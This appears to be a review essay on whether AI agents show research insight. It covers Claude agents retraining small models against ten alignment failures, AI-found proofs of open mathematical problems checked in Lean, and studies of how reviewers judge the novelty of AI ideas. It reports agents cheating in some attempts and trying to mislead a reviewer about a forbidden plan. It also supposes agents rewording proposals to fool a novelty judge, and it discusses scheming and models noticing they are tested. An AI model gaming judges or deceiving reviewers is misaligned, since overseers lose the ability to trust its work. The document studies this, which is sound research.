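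Diversity also helps only if the best ideas can be identified. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that taste matters most when researchers must choose a direction before they have a goal they can check, as with most alignment questions. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a mild version of this situation by hiding the scoring method from the models on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 went from using computing time about 1.1 times as efficiently as the best human expert to about half as efficiently. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method.

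*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides more direct evidence against variety for its own sake. The study compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with human papers published in 2026. Experts gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. But nobody carried out these proposals, and experts may underrate unfamiliar ideas. Wen and colleagues say that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

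Human taste is not a very reliable standard either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked experienced safety researchers to judge research proposals that Claude had written. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. The benchmark keeps only pairs that a researcher scored far apart and felt very confident about after discussing them with a colleague. On those pairs, other experts agreed with the researcher 77% of the time, while models agreed between about 41% and 60% of the time. People therefore seem to judge proposals better than models do, but mainly in the clearer cases.

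The doubt about taste is also becoming outdated for research where the problem and the score are fixed, because models already choose experiments well there. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Claude Opus 5.5 needs less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same result, although the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). Models in their study still had a weakness that matters for discovery. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

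Choosing which problem to work on is harder to measure, and so harder to train. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as the training signal. One model learned to predict which papers would have more impact, including papers from later years and unfamiliar fields. A second model, trained on the first model's judgements, proposed ideas that the first rated more highly. Citations reflect what other researchers found useful or interesting, so a model trained on them may be good at spotting promising papers in established fields but undervalue a direction that nobody has started to cite.

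## Claude agents on ten alignment failures, compared with human ideas

Wen and colleagues' agents worked on one problem. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, ten alignment failures to reduce, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). They also collected ideas from human researchers on seven of the ten, and in two extra runs let the agents test only methods that another model rated as surprising. Their results are therefore evidence about both the originality and the effectiveness of the agents' ideas.

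### The score

Five agents worked on each failure, sharing a literature survey and a leaderboard. Over the ten runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Each method had to retrain a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) without copying answers from a stronger one.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, called the headroom closed:

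closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for *n* benchmarks is the *n*th root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the headroom on one sycophancy benchmark and 25% on each of two others, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 37%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its score is zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, although this check could miss a loss of around 10 percentage points.

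The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the headroom. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly carried over to Petri, an automated audit in which a Claude model invents conversations meant to provoke the failure and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. This is good evidence that the agents found methods that work, not just ways to score well on particular tests.

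### A new session for every attempt

The fresh session after each tested method looks more like a break than anything else in the study, although the agent reads its memory file of past attempts before continuing. The table compares the fresh session with a person's break from an unsolved problem.

| | A person's break | The agents' fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| When it comes | Often after getting stuck | After every tested method, stuck or not |
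| How long it lasts | Minutes to weeks | No time; the agent starts again at once |
| What is lost | Some memory of the wrong approach | All reasoning, commands and error messages from the last session |
| What remains | The goal, some memory of failed attempts, long-standing habits | The weights, the memory file, the survey and the leaderboard |
| What is new afterwards | Anything the person has come across | A new web search and other agents' results |
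| Processing in between | Possibly unconscious work, and consolidation during sleep | None |

Forgetting is the closest match, but the memory file partly undoes it. If the person looking for a word to go with *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake* came back from her break to a list of her wrong answers, she wouldn't repeat them, but *chocolate* would be in her mind again. A short note may do less harm than a full record, since Gumaan's small model repeated failed commands less often when a description replaced the commands. The leaderboard probably does more than the notes to keep agents on the current approach, because it shows every agent the best method so far, with code ready to extend.

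The web search and the other agents' posts could work as chance cues. Chen and colleagues tested some of these parts by removing them from the sycophancy run. Without the shared forum and leaderboard, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. With internet access already off, removing the survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access alone did not detectably lower the score. But each condition was run only once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, that repeated runs of one condition differed by more than these gaps.

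No agents worked in one continuous context for comparison, so the study can't show whether starting fresh sessions helped, hurt or made no difference. A test would need several teams that start afresh and several that work continuously, all with the same computing budget and number of attempts. It would also need teams that start afresh without the memory file, because otherwise a benefit could come from good notes rather than from clearing the context.

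### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

The 28 researchers had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but they had to come up with the idea themselves. Chen and colleagues then implemented each of the 30 ideas and trained a model with it three times.

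The table gives the best results as headroom closed. The human column includes ideas regardless of whether they passed the check on general abilities, and some failed it. The last column shows how long the team of agents took to overtake the best human idea.

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Best agent method | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 hours |
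| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 hours |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% | 3.5 hours |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 hours |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 hours |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0 hours |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 hours |

The agents won on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at Chen and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour per agent, not counting the computers that trained the small models. A researcher who spent eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

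As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is much less fair than the table suggests. The researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw a score, whereas an agent could see which benchmark its first version had failed to improve, change the method and try again. This feedback matters especially because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but misses the third scores zero. The zeros for reward hacking and social bias may therefore reflect fixable faults in otherwise sound ideas.

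The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts per failure. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. An error of that size couldn't explain the gap on jailbreaks, but it could account for a good part of the gap on deception or sycophancy. Anthropic's comparison for deception, 85% against 20%, is even more uneven, because the first number averages the winners of several long searches and the second averages six untested proposals.

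So the experiment shows that a team of agents with feedback beats a researcher without it, but not who has the better first idea. The hours in the last column suggest that the agents' early attempts were often worse than the best human idea. A fairer test would let researchers revise their ideas against the same scores, or compare their proposals with the first method each agent wrote.

### Two ideas about deception

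For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method use the same basic approach. Both collect the model's own honest answers to plain questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. For example, the model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, can say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it may drop that answer if the user offers a tip for a different one or asks it to continue a document that names Sydney. Both proposals cite earlier work that had already used this approach, called consistency training.

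The two approaches differ in how they prevent side effects. A model that learns to resist pressure may start contradicting everything a user adds. The researcher trained mainly on questions where the model had given in, and included examples in which the user pushed for the correct answer. The agent built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to attend to whether the statement was true.

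The agent's pairs are a neat solution, but matched examples are a standard way to isolate one factor, and 55% of all the agents' methods used them. Neither proposal restructures the problem. Both use the benchmark's description of deception as a mismatch between what the model says with and without pressure, and both would use better training data to remove it.

Chen and colleagues also had three Claude models search the literature and rate ideas from 1 to 100 on *dissimilarity*, how far a method was from published ones, and *surprise*, how hard it would have been for a researcher to predict. The human ideas averaged 45 for dissimilarity and 42 for surprise, compared with 37 and 33 for a matched sample of the agents' ideas and 42 and 36 for the agents' winning methods. On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a sensible adaptation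 that isn't immediately obvious. By these ratings, the human ideas were slightly more original than the agents', though their average for surprise only just reached the higher band.

### Starting from a human idea

Chen and colleagues ran 30 new searches that each began with one of the human researchers' proposals. The agents had to implement the proposal faithfully before improving it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents did not lack good starting points.

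A further experiment on jailbreaks tested whether several starting points would help. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea shared by all five agents, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

The different ideas widened the search at first. Idea entropy began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of every eleven methods belong to the same family.

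This seems to conflict with the earlier weak-to-strong experiment, where assigned directions prevented entropy collapse and improved the result. The jailbreak experiment had seven teams per condition instead of one, so it is the stronger evidence about its own setting. But the settings differ, because Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions, whereas the jailbreak agents got a complete recipe, permission to drop it and a leaderboard where they could see what to do instead. The jailbreak agents may also have had less to gain from assigned directions, because the literature survey already contained a good selection of methods.

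A human idea, like the equation with two equals signs in the matchstick experiments, could help only if it contained a way of looking at the problem that the agents lacked. The two deception proposals suggest that the human ideas often contained nothing of the kind.

### Convergence on familiar methods

For seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the methods. On sycophancy, 98% used one kind of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. This built on a remedy published in 2023 that used artificial training examples. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

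Fresh sessions evidently did not stop this, since all five agents still had the same weights, survey and leaderboard. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training may make the output of AI researchers more correlated than that of people. That is plausible here, but the 30 human ideas, spread over seven failures, are too few to show how strongly human researchers would converge.

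Also, convergence counts as fixation only if the shared approach is unhelpful. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted which training methods some agents could use. Agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning, on any data they chose, reached only 4.5%. Adding one form of self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and an unrestricted run reached 26.4%, so the agents had good reason to prefer self-distillation.

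The unrestricted winner, which was the best method in the run, also used activation steering. This technique shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it generates text. The agent steered the small model away from sycophancy, collected its answers, and trained the unsteered model on them. This is a recombination, because both techniques were known and using one to make better data for the other is a natural way to join them.

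Across the ten runs, the methods grew more complex over time, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones were hardly better. The teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the early, exploratory phase is the productive one, but the easy gains could equally come first in any search. Their diversity data can't distinguish between these explanations, since diversity fell only slightly on average while the scores kept rising.

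An agent can make large gains with familiar methods. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. In about 60 hours, it found a set of about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, that closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent had optimised for that audit, so the two models may differ more on other tests.

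Low novelty also appears outside alignment work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the best solutions that agents produced for a range of AI research tasks. Only 3 of 252 still counted as a novel approach after manual review.

### Allowing only surprising methods

To see whether the agents could come up with anything less familiar, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking with one change, the addition of rejection sampling. Before an agent could train a model, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the literature and rated how surprising the proposal was. Only proposals that scored above 60 went ahead. Each rejection used up one of the agent's iterations, but the agent could submit as many proposals as it liked.

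The table compares the winning methods with and without the filter.

| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Dissimilarity | 47 | 57 | 47 | 69 |
| Headroom closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Petri audit | Clearly safer than the untrained model | Barely safer than the untrained model | Less safe than with the filter | Much safer than without the filter |

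The filtered methods also scored well above the human ideas, which had scored 36 for surprise on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking. The agents may have been capable of more original work all along, but proposed the method they most strongly associated with the problem until the filter made them look further.

The rise in surprise is weak support for this, because the filter guaranteed most of it. Nothing scoring below 60 could enter the search, so a winning score in the sixties is expected. The rise in dissimilarity is more informative, since the filter didn't select for it directly. The best evidence is that the methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks, since an agent could presumably satisfy the judge with something strange and useless.

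Alternatively, the filter may have mostly selected the judge's mistakes. Suppose the true surprise of the agents' proposals averages 35 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. About one proposal in 26 would then score above 60. A proposal that scored 64 would have a true surprise of only about 50 on average, because high scores tend to come from good ideas that the judge also overrated. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on how reliable AI judges of novelty are. But with unlimited submissions, the top scores almost certainly overstate the proposals' surprise to some extent.

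Agents can also learn what a judge likes. In the main runs, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 8 of those the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. An agent whose proposal is rejected as unsurprising might likewise keep the method and describe it in less familiar terms. Blind ratings by human experts, based on the code instead of the agent's description, would help show how often that happens.

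The audits don't clearly favour either reading. The surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one in conversations it had not been optimised for, as one would hope of a better idea. The surprising method for sycophancy scored higher than the ordinary one on the benchmarks but worse on the audit, so it may have exploited something particular to the benchmarks. Each failure had only one filtered run, and the sycophancy scores had varied from 17% to 29% when Chen and colleagues changed other parts of the harness.

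The agents can probably produce a wider range of workable methods than they usually propose, though two runs aren't enough to establish how much wider. That is a form of latent originality, but it doesn't show that the agents restructured either problem, because the judge rated how predictable a method was, not how the agent arrived at it. In Poincaré's account of invention, the same mind forms the combinations and selects among them. Here the agents supplied the candidates, and the researchers had a separate model reject the obvious ones.

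## AI proofs of open problems and the role of a checker

The filter for surprising alignment methods relied on an AI judge that could be wrong. Mathematics has a much better filter in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and Lean confirmed some of the most important proofs. If a person had found these proofs, colleagues would have credited that person with insight. The proofs are the best evidence so far that AI can match the results of human insight, but they reveal much less about how the AI found them.

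### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, the solver gives each variable a value from a fixed list. Each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the only acceptable value of the other. Suppose the values run from 0 to 4, wrapping around to 0, and the rules are *y* = *x* + 1, *z* = *y* + 2 and *z* = *x* + 4. The first two rules give *z* = *x* + 3, so no choice of values satisfies all three, although any two can be satisfied together.

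If some assignment satisfies every rule, a computer can find it quickly by trying each value for one variable and working out the rest. This method fails when even the best assignment breaks a few rules, because one broken rule can make every value worked out from it wrong. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard even to tell games in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from games in which hardly any can. Roughly, this means that a fast method for telling them apart could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

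In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by an unreleased internal model, with a Lean version. The theorem, as listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), concerns 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about whether a logical formula has a solution. For any fixed *ε* and *δ* between 0 and 1/2, the proof gives a fast way to turn a formula into a unique game such that

- if the formula has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − *ε* of the rules;
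- if it has no solution, no assignment satisfies more than a share *δ*.

When both numbers are 0.01, the best assignment satisfies either at least 99% of the rules or at most 1%. A fast method for telling which case holds would also give a fast method for solving 3SAT.

The conjecture also implies limits on approximation. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. The model also proved this limit without relying on the conjecture.

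### What was new in the construction

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published text messages about the proof from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

Proofs in this area often encode each value as a string of bits, so that a test can detect a false encoding by comparing only two bits. The standard "long code" records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. With five possible values there are 2⁵ = 32 such questions, so the string has 32 bits. A noise test picks a question at random, changes it slightly and compares the two answers. The answers usually agree if the string encodes a single value, and agree less often if it mixes many values. A later "short code" keeps only some of the questions. According to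 Moshkovitz, the model used a strange recursive construction instead of either code, and she called this construction "alien craziness".

Wen and colleagues also called some of their agents' ideas alien, but the parts of overlap density had close precedents. For this proof, a specialist knew of no precedent for the code it uses. The proof would probably count as invented on Jaffe and Sherburn's scale, which no solution in their study did. A new code is also a new representation, since it changes what the test can examine.

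However, this was Moshkovitz's first reaction, and closer study could reveal a precedent she missed that night. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far. Moshkovitz also thinks there may be a more natural proof using a different code.

### The public record of the search

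The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company told reporters that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If so, the typical result did not depend on anything like incubation, because the model did not set the problem aside and come back to it.

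*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. About 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, so it fully solved roughly 6% of the problems. This matters when comparing the model with people, because a mathematician may spend a career on one problem, while the model could fail on thousands and still have hundreds of successes.

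Some of the 4,000 may also have been easier than they looked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that a reputation for difficulty can discourage people from trying. That does not explain the Unique Games Conjecture well. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI proof, so experts were working on the problem at the time.

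The averages do not show how the model found this particular proof. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. One summary accompanies the Unique Games papers, but its file name refers to semidefinite thresholds, so it seems to cover a companion result. There is no public record of how many attempts the main proof took, where the model got stuck, or whether it tried the older codes before inventing its own.

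Even a summary would be limited evidence. In August, for an earlier set of ten proofs, OpenAI had the model use its unpublished reasoning to reconstruct how each proof came together (Willison, 2026). The result is rather like Poincaré's account of his own discoveries, a tidy story written afterwards. The model did have its original reasoning to consult, but readers can't see what it left out.

### The invariant subspace problem

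When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller space that a transformation maps into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two) has an invariant line. The invariant subspace problem extends the question to Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

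In December 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The counterexample is an operator made of many small shifting blocks, coupled so that it maps no smaller nonzero closed subspace into itself. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The auditors rebuilt the formal proof, and it passed three separate proof checkers.

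Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have angles. This kind of object was familiar, but the answer for Hilbert spaces was not obvious. As recently as 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each claimed to have proved that Hilbert spaces have no such counterexample. The release contains a paper and a formal proof, but it doesn't show how the model reached the result. The model's prompts and the number of constructions it tried are not public.

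### Important results with and without new ideas

An important result doesn't have to involve a new representation. One of the October proofs showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which was an enormous step at the time towards the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. That sounds closer to recombination than to a new representation, although nobody else had managed to make the two methods compatible.

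Another proof concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The natural way to extend this result to fractions was to write a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula, which resembles constraint relaxation in the matchstick problems. But number theorists had also looked for proofs that avoid the formula, so the model may not have been the first to question whether it was required.

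In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. Poincaré thought the most fertile combinations of ideas came from distant fields.

### Searching with a checker

A search can produce a new construction without incubation if it generates many varied candidates and reliably rejects the bad ones. Checking a candidate doesn't require understanding it, finding it elegant or knowing where it came from. Poincaré's filter, a sense of mathematical beauty, might well have rejected the Unique Games code, but Lean checks whether a proof is valid regardless of its beauty.

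The accuracy of the filter matters more than it may seem. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are right and *f* the share of wrong candidates that the filter accepts. If it accepts all the right ones, then

share of accepted candidates that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right. A perfect checker accepts only right candidates, but if a judge lets through 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the candidates it accepts are right. Generating ten times as many candidates produces ten times as many right ones, but 91% of those accepted are still wrong. Generating large numbers of unlikely ideas is therefore worthwhile with a nearly perfect checker, but often not with a merely good judge.

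OpenAI's model may not have worked this way. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI said it would add more as it obtained them. For the others, at least, a complete Lean proof can't have been the filter during the search. The model may have criticised and revised its own drafts in ordinary language, which is a less reliable check. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

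The amount of computation is also evidence that the model did not search blindly. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of thinking corresponds to 1 to 20 million tokens. If a full draft of a long proof takes 50,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 to 400 drafts. This is a tiny fraction of the arguments one could write, so the model must already have been good at choosing what to try.

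### Why search still needs a representation

A famous puzzle shows how much that choice can matter. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. A solver who thinks about where to put the dominoes faces a vast number of arrangements. A computer could check any one arrangement instantly, but that barely helps, because no arrangement works and the solver would have to rule out all of them to find that out.

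The answer is easy once you consider the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black and one white square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which no arrangement of dominoes can cover. The checker could confirm this argument too, but someone first has to think of counting colours.

The best objection to the idea that search can replace insight is that a search is limited to what its representation allows, and a checker cannot provide a better representation.

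But a search can also try out different representations. A proof in Lean may introduce any definitions its author likes, so a model can propose a new code or a colouring of the board as another candidate. Restructuring then happens within the search rather than before it. Like the theories of human restructuring, this doesn't explain where the new representation comes from. For a language model, the ability to propose one must come mainly from training. A strange idea can survive because of the checker, but to learn why the model thought of it, researchers would need the full record of its reasoning, including whether it tried the usual codes first and what made it stop.

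### Alignment research without a checker

Even in mathematics, people have to decide whether the computer has checked the right statement. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof first made sure that it concerned Hilbert spaces, not the broader class for which counterexamples already existed. They also removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, and the proof failed, as it should have. Alignment research often consists mostly of this kind of judgement.

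Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and each generation helps make the next one safe. At each stage, people and agents must estimate the probability that the new AI is secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

One reason is that agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people miss. Agents may also make errors that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. And some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

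Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers start out thinking a new AI is equally likely to be scheming or not, and that ten papers each provide two-to-one evidence against scheming. If the papers are independent, the combined odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only two to one and the chance is 33%. Each paper could be sound in both cases, and the mistake would be treating them as independent when they aren't.

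Researchers in other sciences make such mistakes and later correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an ether carried light waves until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. OpenAI could likewise withdraw or repair a faulty proof with little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on later correction, because an overconfident safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

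The argument is most convincing for systems more capable than people. Researchers can observe and correct failures in weaker models, as they did in the experiments on ten alignment failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of testing works now but doubt that the techniques will carry over to much stronger systems. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn about powerful AI from weaker AI, and no program can grade answers to that question.

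### Turning questions into benchmarks

An optimist could reply that researchers can make more alignment questions gradable. The "performance gap recovered" metric, for example, turned part of a vague worry about supervising more capable machines into a number. With a good benchmark, people can take their time over one judgement about the benchmark instead of making thousands of separate judgements about ideas.

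Bowkis and colleagues propose several tests that move in this direction, though they are more pessimistic overall. Researchers could have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many another team finds. They could give non-experts tasks that only experts can grade, then see which methods of AI assistance help most. Or they could give agents the notes and code from a finished research project too recent to be in their training data, and measure how well the agents continue it.

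Such tests would allow real progress on questions such as which review process catches the most errors. Researchers would still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and a mistake in that judgement would do more harm, because if thousands of attempts aim at the same score, many will find the same flaw in it. An error that one team plants may also be easier to spot than one that nobody knows is there.

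Tests based on finished projects have a further drawback for insight in particular, because they compare an agent's answer with the one people found. An agent that saw the problem differently and reached a better conclusion could lose marks. Lean checks a proof without comparing it to a human answer, and it accepted the model's strange code even though Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural one would work.

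## How reviewers and automated checks judge novelty

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that its central idea is new. Researchers judge novelty by asking experts to rate ideas or by having a program compare each idea with earlier papers. Experts have disagreed about whether AI ideas are more novel than human ones, and the programs detect some kinds of repeated idea much better than others.

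### A study that favoured AI ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is now history, but several later studies grew out of it. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting a language model, spending 5.5 hours on average. An agent built on Claude produced ideas on the same seven topics, which included safety and mathematics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which were human. (Some people did both jobs, but nobody reviewed their own idea.)

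The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so if they were normally distributed, a random rating of an AI idea would be higher than a random rating of a human idea about 62% of the time. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

The AI and human ideas were selected differently. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones that did best in a tournament judged by Claude. Each person submitted one idea, which on average they placed in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared the top-ranked of about 200 AI ideas per topic with roughly average human ideas. The reviewers also agreed very little. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed on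 which ideas were good and which were bad 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Carrying the ideas out

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers turn ideas from the first study into finished projects. Each researcher chose some topics and got a random idea from one of them. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

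| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The human ideas had higher final scores on all four measures, but none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four. This is good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better. The people who worked on AI ideas also spent fewer hours on them (94 on average, compared with 113), although reviewers rated the two groups' code as equally good.

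The fall in novelty scores is odd, because testing an idea doesn't make it less new. Reviewers may recognise a familiar method more easily in a full paper than in a proposal. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else. In the first study, novelty and excitement ratings had a correlation of 0.72, so a novelty score may partly measure how promising an idea sounds.

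### Searching for copied ideas

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an early automated research system.

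The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers, part by part. A 4 meant that much of it mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure is 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

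One of the confirmed copies was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its method matched the one in a 2023 paper on estimating a language model's uncertainty, but with new names for the parts. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the match.

A score of 4 is closer to recombination than to copying, so the share of confirmed copies is really 14%. More importantly, Gupta and Pruthi didn't have anyone search human proposals with the same suspicion, so their study can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do. Experts who expect copying may also overestimate it. The original authors lowered a score by at least two points in four cases, and the confirmed figures reflect those changes. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

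### Newer comparisons

Newer systems may do better. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts each rated proposals from five systems. For novelty, Google's Co-Scientist and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.17 out of 5, while a simpler system that criticises and revises its own draft averaged 2.17. But each average comes from only six ratings, and the study included no human ideas and no search for copied methods. Since the 2024 reviewers accepted a copied method, high ratings alone are weak evidence of originality.

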